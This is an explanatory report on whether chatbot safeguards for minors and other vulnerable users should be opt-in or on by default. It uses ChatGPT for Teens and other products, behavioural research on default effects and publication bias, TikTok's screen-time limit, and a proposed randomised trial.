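# Opt-in protective modes versus safe defaults for vulnerable chatbot users

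## What the protections are and how they reach a user

General chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, are used for many purposes, from homework to cooking. Companion chatbots are used for an ongoing social or emotional relationship in which the program plays a friend, partner or invented character. The two overlap, since many people also confide in general chatbots. Because minors and adults in distress use both kinds, companies have added safeguards such as filters on sexual and violent content, limits on roleplay, reminders to take a break and alerts to parents.

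A company that builds a safeguard must also decide how it will reach the people who need it. An opt-in safeguard stays off until the user or a parent turns it on, while a protective default is on from the start and stays on unless someone turns it off.

If a 15-year-old opens a chatbot account and enters a birth year that makes them 19, the protections they get depend on the chatbot's design.

| Design | How it works | What the 15-year-old with the false birth year gets |
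|---|---|---|
| Opt-in protection | Off until the user or a parent turns it on | Nothing, unless someone acts. A true birth year would have made no difference |
| Forced choice at sign-up | The user must pick "on" or "off" before the first chat | Whatever the teenager picks |
| Age-assigned default | On only for users whom the service judges to be under 18, or who have not shown that they are adults | Nothing, if the service believes the birth year. Protection, if it wants proof |
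| Locked default | On, and the protected user cannot turn it off alone | Nothing, if the lock covers only known teen accounts |
| Universal default | On for every user, whatever their age | Protection, until the teenager turns it off |
| Exclusion of minors | Under-18s may not use the product, or some part of it | The full adult product, without the safeguards for minors |

These designs can be combined because a lock determines who may remove a safeguard, while the designs in the other rows mostly determine who starts with it. If anyone could remove a universal default with one tap, this teenager could turn it off as soon as they found the settings menu. Requiring proof of age would prevent that, but adults who wanted to remove the safeguard would have to supply proof too.

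ChatGPT combines an age-assigned default with a lock. Users give their age at sign-up, and OpenAI then predicts from how an account is used whether its owner is a minor. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, this prediction can override a stated birth date, so the 15-year-old might still be protected. Early in the rollout, OpenAI also promised to default to the under-18 version whenever it was not confident about someone's age.

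Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates media and technology for families, tested this for *ChatGPT for Teens*, its autumn 2026 risk assessment. Testers registered several accounts as belonging to 19-year-olds and sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days. They talked about locker combinations and middle-school homework, and said outright that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies, yet every account stayed an adult account. The system also weighs how long an account has existed, so a one-week test cannot show that prediction never works. But it suggests that the teenager in the example could spend at least the first week as a missed minor, a person under 18 whom the service treats as an adult.

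### ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI began with opt-in protection. *Introducing parental controls* (2025) announced settings and alerts for parents who link their account to a child's. In January 2026 OpenAI reported that it was rolling out age prediction, and on 18 August 2026 it launched ChatGPT for Teens, a teen mode. A teen mode is a set of restrictions and features that a chatbot applies to accounts of people aged 13 to 17. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, Torney and Radesky contrast YouTube Kids, which is a separate app, with ChatGPT for Teens, which is the ordinary product with different settings.

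ChatGPT's teen mode starts automatically when a user's stated, verified or predicted age indicates that they are under 18, according to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT for Teens*. A filter named "Reduce sensitive content" then makes ChatGPT more cautious about gore, dangerous viral challenges, extreme beauty standards, and sexual, romantic or violent roleplay. Under OpenAI's rules for the model's behaviour, described in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), ChatGPT also should not use romantic language with a minor, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. The mode adds break reminders, a caution before some image uploads, and homework reminders that suggest "study mode", in which ChatGPT gives hints and questions instead of the solution. Having the settings on does not guarantee that the model follows its rules.

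Alerts and most parental controls work only when the parent's and child's accounts are linked. The table draws on OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* and on Common Sense Media's tests.

| Feature | Position at the start | What the teenager can do | What a linked parent can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce sensitive content | On | Cannot turn it off | Can usually turn it off |
| Safety alerts to a parent | Off; on once the accounts are linked | Can end them by unlinking | Chooses how they arrive |
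| Quiet Hours (no access to ChatGPT) | Off | Can get around a parent's schedule by changing the device's time zone | Sets the hours |
| Study Hours (new chats start in study mode) | Off | Can leave study mode by deleting a prefix from the message | Sets the hours |
| Voice, image generation, health features, use of chats to train models | Available | Cannot change the parent's setting while linked | Can turn each one off |

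In the last row, "enabled" is OpenAI's term for the permissive default. The teenager can use voice mode, and OpenAI can use the teenager's conversations to improve its models, unless a parent turns these settings off. Quiet Hours and Study Hours start with no hours scheduled. A parent who links accounts but changes no settings therefore gains little beyond the alerts. Most of the parental controls require two opt-in steps, first linking the accounts and then changing each setting. Teenagers without a linked parent still get the teen mode, as Common Sense Media notes, but nobody receives alerts about them, and they have to schedule any Quiet Hours themselves.

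The alerts are deliberately limited. When the system flags a conversation for serious self-harm concerns or signs of disordered eating, trained reviewers check it before OpenAI contacts the parent. OpenAI may also alert the parent when it deactivates the teenager's account over conversations about violence. The parent learns the type of concern but never sees the transcript.

A parent and teenager must both agree to link their accounts, and either can unlink them at any time. If the teenager unlinks, OpenAI notifies the parent, who can no longer manage settings or receive safety alerts. Any block the parent placed on the health features also ends. The content filter stays on, and the teenager cannot remove it, because it depends on the account's age category, not on the link.

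Adults placed in the teen mode by mistake can leave it by proving their age to Persona, an outside company that asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both.

ChatGPT's sensitive-content filter changes from a locked default to an opt-in protection when a user turns 18. According to OpenAI's *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT*, teenagers cannot turn the filter off. It switches off automatically when the account moves to the adult version, and the user can then turn it back on. Doing so does not restore everything else the teen mode provided, according to OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*.

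### Where other products stand

Character.AI, a companion platform where people talk with invented characters, has moved to excluding minors from open-ended chat. Fortune (2025) reported that the company, after several lawsuits accusing it of endangering children, would end this chat for under-18s by 25 November 2025 and introduce age assurance, meaning any method of establishing a user's age or age range. The rest of the site remains open to teenagers, who can still make things such as videos, stories and streams there, according to eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator.

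The company has since filed for bankruptcy, as *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) announced in October. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition as the winning bidder for the consumer platform, which is to keep running. Character.AI's chief executive, Colin Adams, said the new owner was committed to the platform's safety standards. But the exclusion of minors began as a company policy, which a new owner can change where the law allows.

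In January 2026, Meta announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters, the companion part of its service, but let them keep using its general assistant, Meta AI, with content limits based on age. The suspension also covered people who said they were adults but whom Meta's age prediction system classified as teenagers.

Google has applied protections to teenagers by default, based on their age, since it opened its chatbot, now called Gemini, to them in 2023. In 2025 it added access for children under 13 through Family Link, its system of parent-managed accounts. These children can use Gemini by default, and it is up to the parent to turn it off.

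Replika, a dedicated companion app, allows only adults under its terms of service. A rule like this protects the 15-year-old with the false birth year only if the age check detects that the user is a minor.

Some protections are universal defaults, although companies seldom present them as settings. For example, ChatGPT's rule against giving instructions for suicide applies to adults as well as minors. A forced choice at sign-up is harder to find. The closest feature in ChatGPT for Teens is a pop-up where the teenager chooses how to proceed with an assignment, with "Show me the answer" as one of the options.

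People who want children protected disagree about which of these designs to prefer. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, favours transparency, better parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. Ambrose regards age verification, content restrictions and blanket bans as ineffective ideas carried over from social media regulation. Common Sense Media wants OpenAI to keep known teenagers off ChatGPT until independent tests show that the protections work, and to treat anyone not verified as an adult as underage. Much of the dispute is about who should have to act, since Ambrose's approach leaves much of the work to parents, while Common Sense Media's would put it on the company and on adults, who would have to show their age. Torney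 and Radesky, writing for Common Sense Media, add that parental controls have failed most families on social media because people do not understand or adopt them.

### Who counts as vulnerable

Here, a vulnerable user is someone more likely than most adults to be harmed by a chatbot's ordinary replies. Vulnerable users include minors, people in a mental health crisis, and people with a cognitive impairment such as dementia or an intellectual disability. These groups overlap, as with a suicidal 15-year-old.

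Age is the only source of vulnerability that services routinely try to establish, largely for practical reasons. A date of birth never changes, appears on official documents, and can be requested on a sign-up form without causing much offence. A crisis can begin and end within days, and the conversation itself is often the first sign of it that a service could see. ChatGPT does respond to such signs, but responding to a message is different from placing an account under protection in advance. Cognitive impairment may last for life, but a company would have to collect medical information from everyone to identify it, and some of the people affected would not realise that the question applied to them.

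Most protections for adults, beyond those that apply to everyone, are opt-in. In ChatGPT, adults can turn on the content filter, and eligible adults can use Trusted Contact to name one person whom OpenAI may notify if it detects a serious concern about suicide. Trusted Contact helps an adult in crisis only if they set it up beforehand.

### How many minors use chatbots

The newest broad figures for the United States come from Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a March 2026 survey of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17. Overall, 67% had used an AI chatbot, including 58% of those aged 9 to 12, 71% of those aged 13 to 15 and 77% of those aged 16 and 17. ChatGPT was the AI used most often by 40% of all the children, far more than any other AI.

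ChatGPT's terms set a minimum age of 13, so they exclude some children in the youngest group. Its teen mode is for ages 13 to 17. An 11-year-old must give a false age to open an account, but can also use ChatGPT without one. The group's 58% figure covers every kind of chatbot, so it doesn't measure how many children use ChatGPT in either way.

Companion platforms have large numbers of young users as well. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) reports a claim by state attorneys general that Character.AI holds the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. These are counts of accounts rather than people, and they don't distinguish active accounts from inactive ones.

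Among the children who use AI in any form, 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it, or nearly a third of everyone surveyed. The share was higher among those who often or sometimes felt lonely (45%) than among those who hardly ever or never did (31%). A survey taken at one point in time cannot show whether lonely children turn to AI or whether heavy use makes them lonelier.

Parents may know little of this. In the same survey, 44% of children said no parent or guardian had talked to them about using AI safely. Of those who had used chatbots, 17% said a chatbot had shown or told them something that was not all right or not meant for their age, and only a third of that group had told a trusted adult. Protections that a parent must turn on therefore depend partly on parents who have not heard of any problem.

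## What theory predicts about opt-in and default protection

Parents who haven't heard of a problem have little reason to open a settings menu, and most teenagers have even less. Over decades of research, often on pensions and insurance, economists and psychologists have repeatedly found that people tend to keep the setting they start with, even when changing it takes almost no effort. If chatbot users behave the same way, a company's choice to turn a safeguard on or off by default largely determines how many people end up with it.

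### Why starting settings persist

Dinner, Johnson and colleagues (2011), in *Partitioning Default Effects*, examine three explanations: effort, implied endorsement and reference dependence.

The effort of opting in includes deciding what one wants as well as changing the setting. To get ChatGPT's safety alerts, a parent must decide whether they are worth an argument with the teenager, then link their accounts. Sunstein and Thaler point out in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron* (2003) that people may forget or put off even a trivial task.

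Implied endorsement means that people take the default setting as a recommendation. A parent who finds voice mode available on a 14-year-old's account may assume that OpenAI judged it suitable.

Reference dependence means that people judge a change by what they would give up from their current state. A new filter is a loss to a teenager whose chatbot has always played romantic characters, but not to one who started with the filter. Dinner and colleagues argue that people first look for reasons to keep what they have, and that those reasons make reasons to change harder to recall.

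They tested the three explanations on 190 adults, who imagined that a contractor had fitted one kind of light bulb in their home and would swap it for another kind at no charge. When the contractor had fitted cheap, inefficient bulbs, 43.8% kept them. When the contractor had fitted efficient ones, only 20.2% chose the inefficient kind. Participants' ratings of how much convenience or the contractor's apparent wishes had influenced them did not predict who kept the default, but the thoughts they listed did. They listed more points in favour of whichever bulb was already in place.

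However, an imaginary swap takes no work, unlike linking two accounts, so this experiment could hardly have shown that effort matters much. *Why Default Nudges Work*, a preprint on an online experiment and brain scans, also supports reference dependence. It attributes the effect of defaults to the sense of already owning them. Columbia Business School's summary of a meta-analysis gives endorsement a larger role. Defaults were more likely to work in studies that made them look like advice or like the status quo.

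The explanations lead to different remedies. If the effort of linking stops parents, a simpler process should bring in many more of them. If they see the current settings as normal or recommended, simplification will help less, because they would still need a reason to change them.

### Why people at risk may not opt in

Brot-Goldberg, Layton and colleagues (2023), in *The Behavioral Foundations of Default Effects*, tested whether people overcome their inertia when they have a lot to lose. They studied Medicare Part D, the American drug insurance programme for older people. The programme assigns some low-income members to a plan at random and lets them switch at the start of any month. Some of them are assigned a plan that covers few of the medicines they take.

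Members with the worst-fitting plans cut their drug consumption by 12.6%, about three times as much as members whose plans fitted better. Yet they were only 2.3 percentage points more likely to choose a plan for themselves than members with the best-fitting plans. If effort were the main obstacle, many more of them should have acted, because they had more to lose. Brot-Goldberg and colleagues conclude that attention varies for reasons largely unrelated to the stakes. In a separate test, 26.5% of members chose for themselves on some occasions and accepted the assigned plan on others. A chatbot user might likewise pay attention to the settings months before the danger arises, or only after it has passed.

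Opting in also takes knowledge and spare capacity, which people in difficulty often lack. *Who is a Passive Saver Under Opt-in and Auto-Enrollment?* reports that automatic enrolment raised retirement saving mainly among people with low financial literacy. According to The Regulatory Review's *Active Choosing versus Default Rules*, many poor American children missed out on the national school lunch programme because the application was too difficult, and automatic enrolment then brought in up to 250,000 more children. *A Life of Its Own* (2026), a paper on companion chatbots, notes that smart-speaker owners make limited use of mute buttons and recording histories.

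Protections that depend on a parent could also miss the young people at highest risk, just as studies requiring parental consent tend to do (Cha, Shukla and colleagues, 2026). Their paper, *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"*, draws on interviews with 19 social workers, therapists and other practitioners who work with vulnerable young people. One criticised a chatbot for advising a child without enough food to talk to a parent, since the parent's addiction might be why there was no food. A parent in that state is unlikely to set up safety alerts.

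None of this evidence measures who turns on a chatbot safeguard, and some people at risk do seek protection. But the evidence gives little reason to expect that high stakes alone will produce high uptake (the share of eligible users or parents who turn on an opt-in protection).

### A simple model

Suppose that, without any protection, at-risk users would have 1,000 harmful exchanges with a chatbot. A rough estimate of what a safeguard achieves is:

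harmful exchanges prevented = 1,000 × coverage × effectiveness

Coverage is the share of at-risk users who have the protection on. Effectiveness is the share of those users' harmful exchanges that it stops. The inputs in the table are illustrative, not measured.

| Design | Coverage | Effectiveness | Prevented | Still happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in protection | 2% | 80% | 16 | 984 |
| Age-assigned default | 88% | 80% | 704 | 296 |
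| Age-assigned default, weaker protection | 88% | 40% | 352 | 648 |
| Universal default | 97% | 80% | 776 | 224 |
| Universal default, weaker protection | 97% | 40% | 388 | 612 |

With effectiveness equal, the difference between 16 and 704 comes entirely from coverage. Each extra percentage point of coverage prevents another 8 harmful exchanges, while making the opt-in tool flawless at 2% coverage would only raise the number prevented from 16 to 20.

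An opt-in tool can still outperform a default if the default is crude enough and uptake is high enough. To match the weaker age-assigned default, an opt-in tool that is 80% effective would have to be turned on by 44% of at-risk users (0.88 × 0.40 ÷ 0.80 = 0.44), which is 22 times the uptake in the table.

A forced choice at sign-up would probably fall between opt-in and default protection. Carroll, Choi and colleagues found in *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (2009) that pension enrolment was 28 percentage points higher when new employees had to decide whether to join than under opt-in. Adding 28 points to the opt-in coverage in the table would prevent 240 harmful exchanges. This estimate is probably too high, because employees have more reason to want a pension than teenagers have to want a filter.

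The choice between age-assigned and universal defaults is closer. Adults may not tolerate a filter strict enough for a 13-year-old, so a company may have to loosen a filter that applies to everyone. With the coverage figures in the table, the universal default protects less than the stronger age-assigned default if the universal default's effectiveness is below about 73%.

However, the figure of 704 holds only if every at-risk user is a minor. An age-assigned default does not protect an adult in crisis whom the service correctly identifies as an adult. If adults had 30% of the harmful exchanges, the age-assigned default would prevent about 493, while the universal default would still prevent 776. If the adult share were above about 45%, even the weaker universal default would prevent more than the stronger age-assigned one.

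### What the model leaves out

The formula treats all at-risk users as equally at risk. In *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025), parents and experts judged real companion chats partly by how heavily the young person used the chatbot and by any history of trauma or mental health problems. Coverage should therefore count harmful exchanges instead of users. If the 2% who opt in have careful parents and half the average risk, opt-in protection prevents 8 harmful exchanges instead of the 16 expected at average risk. If they opt in because they know they are in danger, and have five times the average risk, it prevents 80.

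Defaults have a similar weakness. Some of the 12% that the age-assigned default misses may have lied about their age to reach riskier material. If that 12% had 30% of the harmful exchanges, the default would prevent 560 harmful exchanges instead of 704.

A safeguard can also block help. Cha and colleagues showed practitioners real chatbot replies to invented messages from young people, and several thought that a refusal could leave the young person worse off. One warned that a young person who already feels alone could learn from a refusal never to reach out for support. These are professional judgements of single replies, not measured outcomes, but they give reason to doubt that blocking an exchange always prevents harm.

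Suppose the same users would also have 1,000 helpful exchanges, and the protection wrongly blocks 10% of them. At 2% coverage they lose 2 helpful exchanges, and at 88% they lose 88. A company cannot simply subtract these losses from the harms prevented, because losing a referral to a counsellor may matter more or less than avoiding a bad reply. But making a safeguard the default spreads its mistakes as widely as its benefits, so a company has more reason to test it thoroughly before launch than if it were optional.

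Some users will leave for a service with weaker protections. If a quarter of the 704 prevented exchanges happened there instead, the default would still prevent 528. But if each exchange that moved became four harmful ones, the default's whole benefit would disappear. Users who chose a protection themselves have less reason to leave, though a teenager whose parent turned it on may be just as keen to go.

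The formula also leaves out the burden on adults. A universal default that they can remove with one tap burdens them very little, but proving their age with a selfie or an ID means giving up some privacy. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2025), called ID checks a privacy compromise for adults but a worthwhile trade-off. OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* calls using the under-18 version in cases of doubt the safer route, but this also wrongly restricts more adults by treating them as minors.

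Default protection can also give parents false reassurance. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* stressed that the new protections are no guarantee and do not give families complete oversight. Suppose parents trust the default enough to stop asking about their children's chats, and the number of harmful exchanges before any protection rises from 1,000 to 1,100. The age-assigned default would then leave about 326 of them, up from 296. The increase is modest overall, but it could be serious for minors the default misses, because their parents would be relying on protection that is not there. Opt-in protection can also mislead parents, for example if they assume that linking accounts turns everything on.

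Only assumptions as drastic as the four-for-one exchange would reverse the order of 16 and 704. The order of the stronger and weaker defaults is much less certain, because a stricter filter is likely to block more help and drive more users away.

### The case for letting users choose

People can defend user choice without disputing any of these sums. Sunstein and Thaler, who favour defaults, acknowledge that some objections to paternalism rest on autonomy, the belief that people are entitled to make their own choices, even bad ones. Altman says OpenAI's internal version is "Treat our adult users like adults". On this view, ChatGPT should help an adult, but not a teenager, write a story that depicts a suicide.

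Families also differ in their values and in what their children can handle, so any single setting will be wrong for some of them. Sunstein (2014), in *Active Choosing or Default Rules?*, sees a stronger case for active choosing, in which people must state a preference, when they understand the subject well and their situations vary. Using a mathematical model of pension enrolment, Carroll and colleagues similarly found that active choosing works best when preferences vary widely and people tend to procrastinate, since procrastinators may stay for a long time in a default that does not suit them.

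Chatbot safeguards meet only some of these conditions. Carroll and colleagues also found that financial illiteracy is a reason to prefer a default to a forced choice, and Sunstein makes a similar exception for complex and unfamiliar subjects. Few parents can know what a filter called "Reduce sensitive content" blocks or how often it fails, but they do know when their child should be asleep. A forced choice therefore suits a night-time cut-off better than it suits a rule against encouraging emotional dependence.

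Forcing people to choose is not neutral either. Sunstein (2014), in *Choosing Not to Choose*, argues that it can be paternalistic to insist on a decision from people who would rather leave it to someone else. For Sunstein, whether to require a choice depends largely on how burdensome the decision is and how harmful a mistake would be. Bioethics Today's *Autonomy by Default* adds that opt-in designs and forced choices use up people's limited attention, which itself intrudes on their autonomy. But its examples of good defaults include school meals and voter registration, which give people something. Adults have better grounds to object when a company applies a content filter without asking, because the filter limits what they can access.

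Self-binding, in which people who know their own weaknesses limit their future choices, is a harder case for defenders of defaults. Sunstein and Thaler describe Save More Tomorrow, a plan in which employees agree in advance to save more whenever they get a raise. At the first company to use it, those who joined raised their savings from 3.5% to 11.6% of pay in a little over two years, and very few dropped out. Similarly, an adult who knows that late-night chats make their depression worse might ask a chatbot to stop at 11 p.m. An age check would not identify this person, and imposing the same cut-off by default would annoy most other adults.

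Self-binding works only if it holds when the person is tempted. Sunstein and Thaler imagine a cafeteria with two lines, one of which makes unhealthy food less available, and admit that diners may be tempted to switch to the other line. A chatbot cut-off that users can cancel immediately has the same flaw. A waiting period before cancellation would make it stronger, but it would still help only people who foresaw the danger and signed up in time.

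### The case for protective defaults

Every chatbot starts with some settings, so a company that leaves its safeguards off also influences what users do. Sunstein and Thaler make the same point about a cafeteria whose customers tend to take whatever comes first in the line. The manager could arrange the food to make customers better off, to make them as fat as possible, or at random. The manager could also try to give customers what they would choose on their own, but this is difficult when their choices depend on the arrangement. The argument shows that leaving a safeguard off is not neutral, but whether turning it on is better depends on whether it works and what else it blocks.

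Providers are usually better placed than users to judge whether a protection works, because they can test a filter on many conversations and see where it fails, while a parent sees only a label in a menu. Sunstein and Thaler observe that people choose best where they have experience and good information, as with ice-cream flavours, and worse among medical treatments or investments. But a provider that knows more may still not act in the user's interest. OpenAI's permissive default on training with teenagers' chats, for example, serves the company at least as much as the teenager. The provider's better knowledge is therefore a stronger argument for defaults that outsiders can test than for leaving the decision to the provider.

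Minors' limited capacity to consent is a separate argument for default protection. Sunstein and Thaler cite three conditions for justified paternalism from Dennis Thompson's work on political ethics: the person's judgement is impaired, the intervention is temporary and reversible, and the harm is serious and irreversible. A teen mode that guards against self-harm meets these conditions fairly well, since it ends at 18 and the user is still learning to judge risks. It meets them less well when it blocks milder content for a 17-year-old. A filter that no adult could remove would fail the first condition, because most of the people it covered would not have impaired judgement.

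Sunstein and Thaler's argument for defaults does not justify locked ones. They call their position libertarian paternalism because people remain free to leave the default, and they expressly decline to defend blocking people's choices. A universal default that adults can remove with a tap fits their position. Requiring an ID to remove it is a heavier burden. A teenager who cannot remove the filter at all is not free to leave the default, so a locked default has to be justified by the argument from limited capacity.

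Critics doubt that mild measures stay mild. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* describes a policy agenda that starts with automatic pension enrolment and moves on to more intrusive proposals. ChatGPT went from optional parental controls to a locked content filter for teenagers in about a year. That change is consistent with the critics' worry, but also with a company finding that its earlier measures were too weak.

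An easy exit is also supposed to guard against bad defaults. Sunstein and Thaler suggest that planners who are unsure what is best could pick the default that the fewest people leave. The Medicare evidence weakens this test, because most members stayed even in plans that covered their medicines badly. So if most users stayed under a protective default, that would not prove that the protection suits them. It would prove even less if the default were locked, since teenagers could not leave it.

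Adults in crisis are the hardest case for both sides. Their judgement may be impaired for a few hours or weeks, and if a safeguard is easy to switch off, they can do so just when they need it. Sunstein and Thaler discuss cooling-off periods for decisions that people are likely to regret, and a chatbot could impose a day's delay before a safeguard comes off. Some people would be past the worst by then, but every other adult who wanted the safeguard off would have to wait too.

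## Controlled experiments on default settings

The model in the previous section was based on the assumption that 2% of at-risk users would turn a protection on, and that 88% would have it if the service applied it by age. Experiments on other subjects, from organ donation to shopping, give some idea of how realistic that 86-point gap is. Defaults had a large effect in most of them, but usually a much smaller one than the model's. When TikTok tested a default time limit on teenagers, their behaviour hardly changed.

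### How large default effects are

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 sets of results covering 73,675 people, all from studies that compared an opt-in group with an opt-out group. The average effect was d = 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83).

Cohen's d expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations, a measure of how much individuals vary. In *Generalizability of choice architecture interventions*, Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) illustrate it with a sleeping pill. A pill with an effect of about 0.08 might add 8 minutes of sleep a night. On the same scale, a pill as strong as the average default would add 68 minutes. In the studies of yes-or-no choices, making an option the default raised the share of people who ended up with it by 27 percentage points on average.

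The number of people behind a given d depends on how many would have opted in anyway. For yes-or-no choices, Jachimowicz and colleagues used an arcsine formula, which in its standard form is:

d = 2 arcsin √(share under opt-out) − 2 arcsin √(share under opt-in)

By this formula, a default of average strength would raise an option's share from 50% to about 81%, but from 2% to only about 21%. If the age-assigned default in the model had 21% coverage instead of 88%, it would prevent 168 harmful exchanges instead of 704. That is still about ten times the 16 that opt-in protection prevents. Reaching 88% would take an unusually strong default or a lock.

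The results also vary widely. Of the 58 studies, 46 showed a clear effect in the expected direction, 10 showed no clear effect and 2 showed the opposite effect. Defaults worked better for consumer purchases and worse for environmental choices. Jachimowicz and colleagues speculate that people hold environmental preferences more strongly.

Staying in a pension plan takes no effort, but some defaults need the person's cooperation to work. In a study that Szaszi and colleagues describe, fewer people attended a colonoscopy when they were sent a pre-booked appointment by post than when they had to book their own.

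Requiring people to choose can sometimes work nearly as well as setting a default. *The Limits of Defaults* (White, 2021) describes an organ donation experiment in which 82% of participants chose to donate when donation was the default, 79% when they had to choose either way, and 42% when they had to opt in. Most of those who did not opt in apparently had no objection to donating, but many teenagers who leave a filter off may object to the filter.

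### What survives the dispute over publication bias

Researchers and journals publish successes more readily than failures, so the average effect in published studies tends to be too high. The main dispute about the size of this bias concerns nudges in general. Nudges, such as defaults and reminders, change how a choice is presented but leave every option open.

Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, pooled more than 200 studies. They reported an average effect of 0.45 for all nudges and 0.62 for defaults, and later corrected the overall figure to 0.43. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the data with a method that combines several models of publication bias. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, tried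 three other ways of adjusting for that bias.

| Type of nudge | Average d before correction | Average d after correction |
|---|---|---|
| All nudges | 0.43 | 0.04 or 0.11 (Maier and colleagues); −0.01 to 0.08 (Szaszi and colleagues) |
| Information, such as nutrition labels | 0.25 | 0.00 (Maier and colleagues) |
| Assistance, such as reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 (Maier and colleagues) |
| Structure, including defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 or 0.23 (Maier and colleagues) |
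| Defaults alone, from a separate set of studies | 0.68 | 0.80 (Jachimowicz and colleagues) |

Where Maier and colleagues have two figures, the second uses only the most precise result from each study.

Defaults probably work better than other nudges, but how much better is uncertain. Maier and colleagues give no corrected figure for defaults alone, and their "structure" group combines defaults with other changes, such as offering a different range of options. They call the evidence for this group undecided because its true average effect could be zero or nearly 0.5.

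The 0.80 in the last row comes from trim-and-fill, a method for testing whether published results are lopsided and adding the studies that seem to be missing. It raised the average for defaults because the missing studies seemed to be ones with large effects, whereas it cut the average for all nudges to 0.08 in Szaszi and colleagues' reanalysis. Jachimowicz and colleagues urge caution because tests for publication bias can mislead when results vary this much. Still, the contrast is evidence against the idea that unpublished failures explain the whole default effect.

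Repeating one experiment in many places gives firmer evidence. The 2025 review by Szaszi and colleagues describes a default study that found a significant effect in 10 of 11 separate pools of participants, ranging from about 0.2 to 0.9. Selective publication is an unlikely explanation because the results for all the pools appear together. In their 2022 paper, Szaszi and colleagues also name defaults as an exception to their scepticism about nudges, but their evidence is the meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues, so the paper adds no independent support.

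The near-zero averages are open to question too. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026), a reanalysis on a research-methods blog, notes that 91% of the published estimates were positive. The correction models assume that true effects spread evenly on both sides of the average, so they imply many negative results that nobody has seen. Those results may exist, but the data would look much the same if most nudges did very little and a few did a lot. Data Colada, another research-methods blog, objects to averaging such different interventions, since the average effect of a tax letter and a smaller dinner plate is a poor guide to the effect of either.

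Government trials avoid much of the problem of unpublished failures. *RCTs to scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) analyses the complete records of two American "nudge units", teams that apply behavioural science to public services. Across 126 trials with 23 million people, nudges raised take-up by 1.4 percentage points on average, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. Selective publication, made worse by small samples, explained about 70% of the gap.

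However, these trials do not show that the effects of defaults shrink at scale. In their 2020 draft, DellaVigna and Linos say they excluded default changes, which the units had tried in only one trial. The units mostly tested letters, emails and reminders, so their results are more relevant to a chatbot's break reminders. A company can turn these reminders on for everyone by default, but a user still has to act on each one.

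### TikTok's 60-minute limit

TikTok tested a similar protection on teenagers, a default prompt that appeared after they had used the app for 60 minutes in a day. They could continue by entering a passcode, according to KEYT, a Californian television station. The results emerged from a lawsuit that Kentucky brought against the company. Average use fell from 108.5 to 107 minutes a day, or 1.4%, according to ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*. Teenagers had been averaging 48.5 minutes over the limit, so the prompt cut the time they spent beyond it by at most about 3%.

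North Carolina's complaint calls the 60-minute limit "not, in fact, a limit" (North Carolina Department of Justice, 2024). Yet teenagers may have left the default setting on. Massachusetts, which is also suing, alleges that TikTok has data showing that young users rarely change their default settings. That allegation concerns notifications, about 33 types of which are on by default. A notification setting keeps working if the teenager ignores it, but the time limit worked only if the teenager stopped watching. Someone could leave the limit on for months and still enter the passcode every evening to keep watching. In the model's terms, coverage may have been high while effectiveness was close to zero.

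TikTok also had little reason to make the prompt stronger. The company measured success partly by whether media coverage improved public trust, according to internal documents described in OPB's *States probed TikTok for years* (2024). Kentucky alleges that TikTok planned to revisit the design if teenagers' use fell by more than 10%. Chapman and Steinberg's *Measuring Risk* (2026) reports that TikTok's leadership initially wanted new screen-time tools to reduce use by no more than 5%.

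The test therefore shows that one weak prompt achieved little, and a limit that was harder to dismiss might have done more. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* gives an average effect of 0.67 for making an option less convenient and 0.58 for defaults, though these averages rest on only 5 and 14 results, respectively. The TikTok figures may also mislead, because the states suing the company chose documents that supported their case, and an average can hide a larger drop among teenagers who wanted to cut down.

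### A trial that would test chatbot protections directly

The main meta-analysis of defaults cannot settle the question for chatbots because Jachimowicz and colleagues stopped collecting studies in May 2017, more than five years before ChatGPT's release. A direct test would randomly assign teenagers to different default settings in the same chatbot.

Withholding a self-harm safeguard from some of them would be hard to defend. Quiet Hours would be a better subject, because ChatGPT for Teens starts with none scheduled and a trial would only add protection. The trial could compare four groups:

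| Group | Starting position | Who can remove the block |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-in | No hours blocked | The teenager, after turning it on |
| Forced choice | The teenager must set hours or decline | The teenager |
| Removable default | 11 p.m. to 6 a.m. blocked | The teenager |
| Locked default | 11 p.m. to 6 a.m. blocked | A parent |

All four groups would have the same content filter and safety alerts. Researchers would record who still had the block after a week and after six months. They would also need to measure sleep and night-time use of other chatbots, since some teenagers would switch to those. They would have to ask whether the block had ever kept someone from getting help when they needed it.

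The analysis should count everyone in their original group, including those who removed the block. Teenagers who keep a block probably differ from those who remove it, so leaving out those who removed it would confuse the effect of the setting with the effect of those differences.

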